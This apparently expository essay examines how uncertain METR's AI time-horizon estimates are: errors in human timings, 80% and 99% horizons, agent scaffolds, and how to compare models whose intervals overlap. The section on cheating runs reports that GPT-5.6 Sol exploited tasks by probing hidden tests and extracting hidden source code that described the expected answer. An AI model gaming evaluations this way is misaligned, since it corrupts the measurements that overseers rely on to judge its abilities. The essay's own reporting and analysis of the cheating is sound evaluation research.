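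Barry estimated the size of this effect in two ways. The simpler one capped every recorded time at eight hours. This lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few badly overestimated long tasks can't explain the long horizons.

The other method adds noise on purpose. Barry multiplied the human times by random errors of about the size already in the data, refitted the curves, and repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels. The average horizon of Opus 4.6 increased with the noise. Barry then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise, including the noise originally in the data. For example, if doubling the noise lengthens the horizon by 56% on average, removing the noise should shorten it by 36%, since 1/1.56 is 0.64. Barry obtained this correction for Opus 4.6 with METR's curve, and it lowers the estimate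 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

Barry put the overall cut to the horizon at 25 to 40%, but strongly warned against relying on the numbers and couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0 to 60%. Some of the noisy datasets left the horizon unchanged, and others more than doubled it. Working backwards from them also means extrapolating to a noise level that nobody has observed. For models before Opus 4.5, noise in the human times made little difference to the 50% horizon.

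METR leaves out failed human attempts, which pushes its estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the two successes is about 2.4 hours. The third person would have needed more than six hours, if they could have finished at all, so including them raises the mean to at least 3.3 hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

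Thomas Kwa explained in a note for METR why it ignored people's failed attempts. People often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty, and such failures don't show that the task is long. The right correction for failed attempts is therefore probably smaller than one that treats every failure as evidence of a longer task. For Opus 4.6, this correction and Barry's correction for noise could largely cancel, but we can't tell from Barry's analysis because it didn't include failed attempts.

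A shared error in the human times is more serious. If everyone METR timed was slower than the intended "skilled person" by the same factor, every *t* is too long by that factor. The success curve depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so *h* and both limits of its interval are too long by the same factor. The curve fits exactly as well as it would with correct times, so the error doesn't show in the fit or the interval. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people and found that it moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, GPT-5's horizon, estimated at 138 minutes, could be anywhere from 1 hour to more than 5 hours.

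The human times may share errors. METR says on its methods page that they are probably too long for experts, because the people it times know less about each task than someone who does such work every day. Witkin points out that METR paid people by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also paid bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people in a small sample of recordings spent 25 to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin also reports that the engineers who maintained METR's code resolved issues in it 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired to be timed.

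METR intends its human times to describe someone new to the project, and much of the maintainers' advantage came from already knowing the code. The slower times are therefore the relevant ones for METR's purpose, and dividing every horizon by 5 or 18 would be too simple. But if the question is whether an AI could replace an experienced member of a team, the maintainers' times matter, and METR's horizons may well be several times too long.

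METR could have used different conventions with the same people and recordings, and Kwa estimated that such choices could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, taking the ordinary average of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would make horizons about 25% longer.

Another error could come from which engineers attempted which tasks. If METR's stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easier ones. ErnestScribbler needed more data to test for this and asked METR for it.

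### Runs in which the agent cheats

METR counts a run as a failure if the agent cheated by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In June 2026, this rule affected the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, more than any other factor. METR (2026) detected cheating in a larger share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model used an intermediate submission to reveal information about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

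METR fitted the curve under three different rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Every redraw scores cheating as failure, so the standard interval leaves out uncertainty about that rule. Its upper limit is eight times its lower limit, which looks ordinary for a strong model and is a smaller ratio than for Opus 4.6. Yet both of the other estimates are far above 40 hours.

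None of the rules for scoring runs in which an agent cheats is clearly right. The agent might have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure could understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Excluding these runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. With those runs excluded, the upper limit was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

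METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That seems to me a sensible way to handle such a case, but the evidence comes from outside the time-horizon measurement.

Cheating detection adds its own uncertainty, because the standard rule counts a cheat as a success if reviewers miss it. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so changing a few sentences in the prompt could change a model's estimated horizon.

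### Agent software and token budgets

The software that runs a model as an agent could also affect its horizon. METR mostly uses two such programs. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them, and the program carries out only the best-rated one. Neither is a commercial product, so Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, might produce longer horizons.

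METR (2026) tested this in February and found no clear gain. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. With GPT-5, Codex gave a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. METR suggests that the commercial tools may lose some of their advantage because they are designed for work with a human user. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more, although there was no user.

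A larger budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, made little difference either. Opus 4.5 initially had 8 million tokens per run, and its preliminary horizon barely changed when METR gave it 32 million in Claude Code.

This is reassuring about the two models tested, but a test that finds no significant difference can still miss a moderate one. METR thought that small changes to the commercial tools, such as telling the model not to give up early, might improve the results moderately. It also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. A bug like that on a few long tasks could shift a strong model's horizon, and redrawing from the same scores would reproduce the error.

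### Several errors at once

Barry concluded that reasonable analysis choices generally leave the estimates inside METR's intervals, and that the choice of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty. Most of the changes Barry tried did leave the estimates inside the intervals, but this is weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough.

The intervals for the strongest models are very wide. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its estimated horizon could fall by half or rise fivefold and still be within it.

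A corrected estimate also has its own sampling error. Suppose Barry's correction for noisy human times is right and the horizon of Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, which is well inside the published interval. If the new estimate is as uncertain as the old one in relative terms, its interval runs from about 3.4 to 42 hours. The new lower limit is almost two hours below the published one, which a cautious reader might have relied on.

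Several errors can also occur together. Barry combined some of the changes for Opus 4.6 and got these results. The first column is calculated from Barry's percentages, except the value for METR's own curve.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks only, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| With a 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
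| With one shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull (a curve from survival statistics) | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The published lower limit is 5.3 hours, or about 5 hours 18 minutes. Two of the four estimates in the last column are slightly below it, and the one from METR's own curve is almost exactly equal to it. These are point estimates, with no allowance for sampling error. A few defensible choices in the same direction are therefore enough to move the best estimate down to the interval's lower limit. I wouldn't conclude that the true horizon is about five hours, because removing the public tasks is only one way to choose the tasks and the noise correction is very rough.

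The table also shows why it would be wrong to multiply all the corrections together. Removing the noise lowers the horizon by 36% with METR's curve but by only 6% with the shared slope. Both changes act largely through the slope, so making one leaves less for the other to correct.

Errors that are independent of each other add up as squares on the logarithmic scale. Suppose that sampling gives a margin of a factor of 2 in each direction, as it did for GPT-5, and that a reader puts the 95% margin for a shared timing error at ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3. The combined margin is

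exp(√((log 2)² + (log 2.3)²)) ≈ 3

GPT-5's interval of 68 to 281 minutes would then become roughly 47 to 410 minutes. The factor of 2.3 is an assumption about how wrong the timings could be, and someone who accepts METR's definition of a skilled person might choose a smaller factor. For models that often cheat, the scoring rule can change the estimate more than either of these errors.

### Whether the suite represents real work

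Wider intervals would still describe performance only on the kinds of tasks in METR's suite. If the suite lacks some common kind of work, every resample drawn from it will lack that work too.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin lists other differences from ordinary jobs that METR acknowledged in its original paper. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. METR scored the longer tasks on 16 such features of "messiness". None of the models it tested passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to current ones, but the comparison between clean and messy tasks is still relevant. In later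 work, METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

METR's choice of tasks could also introduce bias. In a note for METR, Kwa explains that METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. AI developers also train models extensively on tasks that a computer can grade, like METR's. Models may therefore be better at METR's suite than at similar work without an automatic grader.

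Time horizons may not work well in some fields, because they depend on longer tasks being harder for AI. That relationship is strong across the whole range of METR's software tasks, but on video understanding METR found only a low correlation between the time a task takes humans and AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If success hardly falls as tasks get longer, the curve is almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% has little meaning however narrow its interval is.

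METR's November 2026 update included some work that calls for judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

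## What does the 80% horizon add, and how certain is it?

An agent that fails half the time is of limited use for many jobs, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. The fitted curve reaches a success rate *p* at a human time of *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). With *p* at 0.8, the term in the first brackets is 1/4, so

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes. If only the slope changed, to 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon.

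METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve, fitted to one set of runs. Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR that the 80% figure was "kind of an afterthought/robustness check", and that it isn't fully independent of the 50% figure because the curve has only two parameters. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for measuring high success rates, but METR has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

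A model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at long tasks, because success on those tasks flattens the curve, and a flatter curve can drop below 80% sooner. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had yet recorded, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released shortly before it. METR attributed the large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to its especially strong performance on longer tasks, which flattened its curve. The difference between 27 and 32 minutes is therefore poor evidence that Opus 4.5 was less reliable than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on half-hour tasks.

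### How a few easy failures move both horizons

Even rare failures on trivial tasks can flatten the curve. For example, suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours makes 100 runs on one-minute tasks. Its chance of success on each run is 99.9% under a curve with a slope of 1 and 98.1% under a curve with a slope of 0.6. The table shows the sum from METR's fitting rule with its sign reversed, so a lower total means a better fit.

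| Result of the 100 runs | Total for slope 1 | Total for slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| One fails | 6.7 | 5.9 |

A single failure in 100 runs is enough to make the flatter curve fit these tasks better, even though the agent's results on tasks that take several hours haven't changed.

The flatter curve still has to fit those longer tasks, so it tilts rather than dropping everywhere. When METR set all of Opus 4.6's runs on tasks under 15 minutes to success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, but the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The two curves cross at a human time of about five hours, where both give the model about a 60% chance of success. The original, flatter curve is lower on shorter tasks and higher on longer ones, so it makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too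 long.

A strong model's published 80% horizon therefore partly reflects how often the model fails tasks that are only a few minutes long. The published horizon can be well below the task length at which the model's actual success rate drops to 80%.

Failures on long tasks can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by shash42, examines Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results in METR's original data. The model passed about 60% (±15 points) of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It solved no tasks of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve below its results on shorter tasks. The post counts only 14 samples in the relevant range, so the 60% figure is itself uncertain.

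Giving all models the same slope makes the estimates less sensitive to such accidents. For Opus 4.6, Barry's shared-slope figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, up from about 1 hour 10 minutes with METR's curve, while the 50% horizon drops to about 8 hours 20 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons falls from 10 to 5.

The shared slope also predicted better than METR's separate slopes when Nguyen and Fithian scored each method's 80% horizons on task families they had left out of the fit. This held under all three ways they weighted the tasks.

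Fitting one shared slope to all models predicts best, but it makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon. The models then rank the same at 80% as at 50%, and the 80% horizon adds nothing about how they differ. Models may well differ in reliability, but 228 tasks seem too few to measure the difference well for each model separately. When two models have similar 50% horizons but different 80% horizons, noise in the slopes is a likely explanation.

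### 80% of what?

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so "80% success on one-hour tasks" is ambiguous. It could mean an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty, or on one picked at random from all one-hour tasks, some of which are much harder than average.

An agent's 80% horizon is different for typical tasks than for randomly chosen ones. For example, an agent with a slope of 1 might pass a typical one-hour task 80% of the time. If a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are as easy as a typical 13-minute task, and a third are as hard as a typical 4.7-hour task, the agent passes 95% of its runs on the easy tasks and 46% on the hard ones. Its success rate is 34 percentage points lower on the hard tasks but only 15 points higher on the easy ones, because a rate of 80% can rise by at most 20 points. Its average over all one-hour tasks is therefore 74%,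 and its 80% horizon for a random task is about 38 minutes.

At 50% success, the gains and losses cancel, so the typical-task and random-task horizons are equal. The choice between them matters only at other success rates.

Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss refitted METR's data with an item-response model and found that difficulty varied widely among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Moss took METR's figures to describe tasks of typical difficulty, and argued that people who want to predict success on a new task should use estimates for randomly chosen tasks instead.

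The table gives the 80% horizons in minutes. The last column is for the newest model in Moss's data at the time, and Kwa supplied its first two figures in a reply to the post.

| 80% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task, Moss | 21 | about 110 |
| METR | about 15 | 42 |
| Random task, Moss | 0.8 | 5 to 6 |

Moss later updated the post to include GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and all the TH1.1 data. The random-task estimate for the best models stayed at roughly 6 minutes. This seemed rather short to Moss, who was used to models completing longer tasks in one attempt, but Moss was willing to believe it.

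Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task meaning. When METR fits its curve, the results near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, including the hard ones. METR never computes an average difficulty for each length, so it has no way to identify a typical task. Barry agreed, and added that variation in difficulty makes a simple curve flatter, which already lowers the 80% horizon. Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR measures typical tasks, but doubted that METR's figure matches the random-task definition either.

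Barry, who had also built an item-response model and used the random-task meaning, still got 80% horizons about twice METR's for the best recent models, though mostly within the uncertainty. Barry suspected that the difference from Moss came from tasks where the human time is only an expert's estimate. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that really takes five, the task looks like an extremely hard one-hour task, and Moss's model counts such errors as variation in difficulty. Barry's horizons were based only on tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Moss accepted that this could explain the shorter horizons, and thought that any 80% estimate would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

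Later work favours METR's side. Nguyen and Fithian use the random-task meaning, and their item-response model averages explicitly over the variation in difficulty. For the strongest AIs, its success curve still nearly coincides with the simple shared-slope curve. If averaging over random tasks cut the 80% horizon by a factor of eight or ten, the two curves would be far apart at 80%. Their closeness is hard to reconcile with a figure of 6 minutes for the best models of late 2025.

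Moss's low figures may still be a useful warning for someone who has to guess how long a job will take before handing it to an agent. Their guesses will contain errors, as the experts' estimates did, and some "one-hour" jobs will turn out to take five hours. The agent will therefore succeed less often on jobs *believed* to take an hour than on jobs that actually do.

### Is the 80% interval wider or narrower?

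METR can compute an interval for the 80% horizon from the same bootstrap by reading the 80% point off every refitted curve. Measured in minutes, that interval is nearly always narrower than the one for the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon is shorter. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is a fairer comparison, and which interval is narrower by that measure depends on how close the model is to saturating the suite.

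For a model well within the suite's range, such as GPT-5, the 80% horizon is subject to uncertainty about both the 50% horizon and the slope. The upper limit of GPT-5's 50% interval is about 4 times the lower limit. Suppose the model's slope is 0.6 but could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, and that errors in the slope are unrelated to errors in the 50% horizon. The slope alone then moves the 80% horizon by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Combined, the two errors move it by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the upper limit of the 80% interval is about 5.3 times the lower limit. The slope range is illustrative, but any slope uncertainty unrelated to errors in the 50% horizon makes the 80% interval wider than the 50% interval.

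When a model solves nearly all the tasks, its 80% horizon can be less uncertain than its 50% horizon, because errors in the slope and in the 50% horizon then tend to offset each other. For example, if a resample leaves out a strong model's failures on hard tasks, the estimated 50% horizon becomes much longer, but the 80% horizon may barely change.

If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is fixed at 1 hour 10 minutes, a slope of 0.91 puts its 50% horizon at 5.3 hours and a slope of 0.34 puts it at 66 hours. Those are the lower and upper limits that Cotra gives for the 50% horizon, so the entire published interval is compatible with a single value of the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is uncertain too, because the model's success rate on one-hour tasks is uncertain. But the suite has many tasks around that length, so the lack of long tasks affects a very strong model's 80% horizon less than its 50% horizon.

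The 80% horizon depends more on METR's choice of method than the 50% horizon does. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable curves that Barry tried for METR gave 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2, and 50% horizons that differed by a factor of 1.5. Most recent models also had somewhat shorter 80% horizons when Barry left out the public tasks. That change alone reduces Opus 4.6's 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 51.

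Most of the other known errors make the 80% horizon estimate too low. Until METR removed it in March, an accidental penalty on steep curves generally lowered the estimate. Using other reasonable curves raises it by up to 100% for recent models, and correcting for noise in the human times might add another 20%. The same changes mostly lower the 50% horizons of strong models, so METR's standard curve probably exaggerates the gap between these models' 50% and 80% horizons.

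For Opus 4.6, "about an hour, and possibly two" is as much precision as the 80% figure can bear, even before sampling error.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, even 99%. The next table shows the 99% horizon for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 1 |
| 80% | 1 h 11 min | 3 h | 2.5 |
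| 95% | 5 min | 38 min | 7 |
| 98% | 1 min | 15 min | 13 |
| 99% | 20 s | 7 min | 21 |

At 99%, the horizon estimate depends almost entirely on the slope, the less certain of the two fitted numbers. It also depends on the curve having the right shape at its far left end, where METR's curve fits badly.

A real measurement would need to count rare failures directly. In the note for METR, Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The number is so large because an agent that fails 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row (0.99^300 is 0.049). With fewer tasks, even a perfect score couldn't rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Five bands would need 1,500 tasks, but TH1.1 has only 228.

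The tasks must be diverse because the failures that matter may come from unusual kinds of tasks that a narrow suite leaves out. They must also be nearly free of mistakes. If 2% of the tasks are broken or have a wrong answer key, no agent can score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. The same error rate would hardly matter for a 50% horizon. Kwa wants such errors to affect far fewer than 1% of tasks.

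METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have had very similar trends. This is plausible but weakly supported, because both horizons come from the same curve. Their agreement mostly shows that the slopes haven't changed much over the years, and it is little evidence about rare failures.

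Some work is only worth automating at very high success rates. Kwa says tasks where failures are costly or hard to detect require 98% or more. An 80% horizon of one hour is not evidence that a model succeeds that often on one-hour tasks, or even on ten-minute tasks.

Retrying may not help much either, because an agent's runs on the same task usually have the same outcome. If failures were independent, a second attempt would raise an 80% success rate to 96%, but the agent will fail again on many of the tasks it fails once. A second attempt also helps only if someone can tell that the first failed.

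People who need high reliability are better off testing the agent on their own kind of work. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 2% of the time, they need it to complete about 150 different tasks without a failure, rather than fewer tasks run repeatedly.

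## If two models' intervals overlap, can one still be called better?

METR added GPT-5 to its chart on 6 August 2025 with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the longest it had published. Grok 4, from xAI, had reached 110 minutes in July, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 92 minutes in April. Both earlier estimates are well inside GPT-5's 95% interval, which ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

Two models' intervals can overlap a great deal even when there is strong evidence that one has the longer horizon, so overlap alone doesn't show that the models are equally good. Point estimates alone aren't enough to rank the models either. GPT-5 has the highest of the three, but another set of tasks might have put Grok 4 first.

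### Overlap between independent estimates

Most statistical work on overlapping intervals concerns independent estimates, where the chance error in one is unrelated to the chance error in the other, as when two clinics treat different patients. *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) compares checking for overlap with the standard test of a difference. When the intervals don't overlap, the standard test also finds a significant difference. When they do overlap, the standard test may still find one, so people who rely on the overlap check miss more real differences.

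The overlap check is too strict because it requires the gap between the two estimates to exceed the sum of their margins of error. A gap that large would arise by chance only if both estimates missed badly and in opposite directions, which is rare when the errors are independent. The correct margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. If the two margins are equal, that is about 1.4 times one of them instead of twice.

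Cumming and Finch's *Inference by Eye* turns this into a rule for reading charts. If two estimates are independent and have similar margins, their difference is significant by the usual convention (*p* < 0.05) when the intervals overlap by no more than about half of one margin. The *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if there were really no difference. When the intervals just touch, *p* is about 0.006.

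The rule works for time horizons if we measure the overlap on a logarithmic scale. Suppose METR tested one model on one suite and got 4 hours (2 to 8), and tested another on an entirely separate suite and got 12 hours (6 to 24). The intervals overlap from 6 to 8 hours, which is about 40% of one margin on the log scale. The difference is significant, with a *p* of about 0.03.

Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, compared effective doses, the doses at which a stated share of subjects respond. An effective dose closely resembles a time horizon, because in both cases the researcher fits a curve to yes-or-no results and reads off the point where it crosses a chosen percentage. The paper's fits were independent, but METR's are not, because METR gives every model the same tasks.

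Cumming and Finch offer no rule for reading overlap in such paired data, and write that the separate margins give "not even the roughest of guides". They also cite research in which a large majority of scientists overlooked a caption identifying data as paired and read the error bars as if the groups were independent. Readers of METR's chart have even less information, since separate bars look the same whether the data are paired or independent.

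### The standard error of the difference

To compare two horizons, take their logarithms, so that the difference between the logs corresponds to the ratio between the horizons. Let *s*A and *s*B be the standard errors of the two log horizons, and let *r* be the correlation between the two estimates' errors. Then

standard error of the difference = √(*s*A² + *s*B² − 2 × *r* × *s*A × *s*B)

The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and close to 1 if the two estimates are nearly always too high together or too low together by similar factors.

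Suppose model A has a horizon of 4 hours, with an interval of 2 to 8, and model B has a horizon of 8 hours, with an interval of 4 to 16. Each limit is a factor of two from its estimate, so the standard error of each log horizon is log 2 / 1.96, or about 0.354. The difference between the log horizons is log 2, or about 0.693.

With *r* = 0, the standard error of the difference is 0.354 × √2, or 0.50. The difference is 1.39 standard errors, so *p* is about 0.17. With *r* = 0.8, the standard error is 0.22, the difference is 3.1 standard errors, and *p* is about 0.002.

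| Correlation *r* | Standard error of the difference | *p* | 95% interval for B's horizon ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.75 to 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

The printed intervals, 2 to 8 hours and 4 to 16 hours, are the same in all three rows, so someone who has only those intervals can't tell whether the evidence that B is ahead is weak or very strong.

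The formula is approximate when the intervals are lopsided, because a single standard error can't describe both sides. A rough remedy is to use the upper side of the interval for the model with the shorter horizon (A) and the lower side for the model with the longer one (B). B's lead disappears only if A's true horizon is well above its estimate or B's is well below. The long upper side of Opus 4.6's interval, for example, has little bearing on whether the model really beats a weaker one, and including it would exaggerate the doubt.

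### Why the errors are correlated

If METR happens to write unusually easy eight-hour tasks, every model it tests on them will look stronger than it is. This shared luck makes *r* positive. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model allows for this because it gives each task the same difficulty for every AI.

The size of *r* depends on whether the models succeed on the same tasks. Suppose model C always solves three of ten 16-hour tasks from different families, and model D always solves five. D's lead is 20 percentage points. If D also solves all three of C's tasks, *r* is about 0.65 and the standard error of the lead is 13 points. If D fails all three, *r* is about −0.65 and the standard error is 28 points. The models' separate success rates, and the margins around them, are the same in both cases.

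Actual models are more like the first case, since the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them. Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR that because models' performance is correlated, error bars for comparisons between them are "a bit smaller". Kwa didn't give a value for *r*, and the value implied depends on what the error bars are smaller than. If "a bit" means 10 to 20%, *r* is about 0.6 to 0.7 if the margin for the ratio of two horizons is being compared with the margin for a single horizon, and about 0.2 to 0.35 if it is being compared with the margin for the ratio when the two models are independent.

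METR's published intervals aren't enough to settle this. As Barry explains in the March analysis for METR, the bootstrap runs independently for each model, so in any given redraw, two models' horizons come from different selections of tasks. The limits therefore show how much each horizon varies, but not whether the two vary together. The task-by-task results contain that information, and METR publishes its raw data and analysis code.

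### Redrawing the same tasks for both models

A paired bootstrap keeps the information that separate bootstraps lose. For two models, one redraw goes like this:

1. Pick families and tasks at random, as in the ordinary bootstrap, but use the same picks for both models.
2. For each picked task, redraw each model's runs separately, because luck in individual runs isn't shared.
3. Recompute the weights and fit a curve to each model's results.
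4. Divide one model's horizon by the other's and write down the ratio.

After many redraws, the middle 95% of the ratios is the confidence interval for the comparison. If it lies entirely above 1, the first model's lead is significant at about the 5% level. This method doesn't require estimating *r* or assuming symmetrical intervals, because the redraws reproduce both the correlation and the asymmetry.

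In the ten-task example, if C's three solved tasks are among D's five, D's lead comes from the two tasks that only D solves. A paired redraw includes at least one of these about 89% of the time, and then D is ahead. In the other 11%, the models tie, so C is never ahead. With separate redraws for the two models, C comes out ahead about 12% of the time, only because C's redraw contained easier tasks than D's.

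Even with pairing, the evidence in this example isn't conclusive. Because of the ties, the 95% interval for the ratio starts at exactly 1. The lead is still fragile because it depends on two of the ten tasks.

A paired redraw would add little computing, because it needs no more curve fits than two separate redraws. Kwa estimates that METR's analysis already involves about 300,000 fits, mostly for the intervals.

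Nguyen and Fithian applied the same principle to METR's public data to test whether their statistical models predict better than METR's shared-slope curve. They calculated the difference in prediction error and put an interval around it, using the 79 task families as the units. A family that is hard to predict raises the error of both methods, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. One could likewise put an interval around the difference between GPT-5's and o3's horizons.

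The result for a pair of models would fit in one sentence, such as "B's horizon is 2 times A's (95% interval 1.3 to 3.1)", but it is harder to show on a chart. Corotto's *Comparative Confidence Intervals* proposes shorter error bars that don't overlap when the difference between two estimates is significant. For A and B with *r* = 0.8, these bars would run from about 3.2 to 5 hours and from 6.4 to 10 hours. On a chart with many models, the bars could only be approximate, because *r* differs from pair to pair. They would also be far too short to show the uncertainty in each model's own horizon, so the ordinary intervals would still be needed.

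### Which leads are large enough?

The next table applies the formula to four pairs of models. The first three rows assume that each interval extends a factor of two in both directions, which was typical for METR's first suite. The last row uses the published intervals, taking the upper side for the model with the shorter horizon and the lower side for the other. The final column gives the lowest correlation at which the lead would be significant.

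| Comparison | Ratio of horizons | *p* if *r* = 0 | *p* if *r* = 0.8 | *r* needed for *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 1.49 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.10 | below 0.001 | 0.31 |

GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 would be significant only if the two models' errors were almost perfectly correlated. Its lead over o3 is more convincing, but to be significant it would still require a higher correlation than Kwa's remark suggests. It was correct to say that METR's estimate for GPT-5 was the longest so far, but the claim that GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Grok 4 was a plausible guess.

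It would be just as wrong to call GPT-5 and Grok 4 equally good. Even with *r* = 0.8, the 95% interval for the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to Grok 4's runs from 0.8 to 1.9. Grok 4's true horizon could be 25% longer than GPT-5's, or GPT-5's could be nearly twice as long as Grok 4's. Cumming and Finch would accept "no difference" only if every value in the interval were too close to equality to matter in practice.

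METR reported a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. It called this an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5 and described the model as a low-risk incremental development. These careful conclusions are about the expected pace of progress and the likely level of danger, and neither requires proof that the newer model beats the older one.

The two Opus models are the best pair from 2026 to compare. METR measured both on TH1.1, and the table's figures for both predate the March correction, so the accidental penalty on steep curves affected both. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes (2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes), and Opus 4.6 was first published at about 14.5 hours (6 to 98 hours). The intervals overlap between 6 and 12 hours, but a correlation of only about 0.3 is enough to make the lead significant. On the higher reading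 of Kwa's remark, *p* is about 0.01 or less, and on the lower reading it is between 0.04 and 0.07. Opus 4.6 very probably had the longer horizon on this suite.

Barry's task-by-task comparison supports the same conclusion, though it covers only the six public TH1.1 tasks on which Opus 4.5 had not passed every run. Opus 4.6 did better on five of them. Four were machine-learning research problems, and the fifth was a symbolic-regression task, which involves finding a formula that fits some data. On that task, the success rate rose from 0 to 83%. Both models failed the sixth task every time. The selection favours Opus 4.6 because it excludes the public tasks that Opus 4.5 passed every time, on which Opus 4.6 could only have tied or done worse.

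### Leads of 10 or 20%

Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is just behind the previous best, 10% ahead of it or 20% ahead. The formula supports this. Suppose a new model's true horizon is 10% longer than the old one's, both intervals extend a factor of two each way, and *r* is 0.8. The new model will have the lower estimate about one time in three. With a true lead of 20%, this will happen about one time in five.

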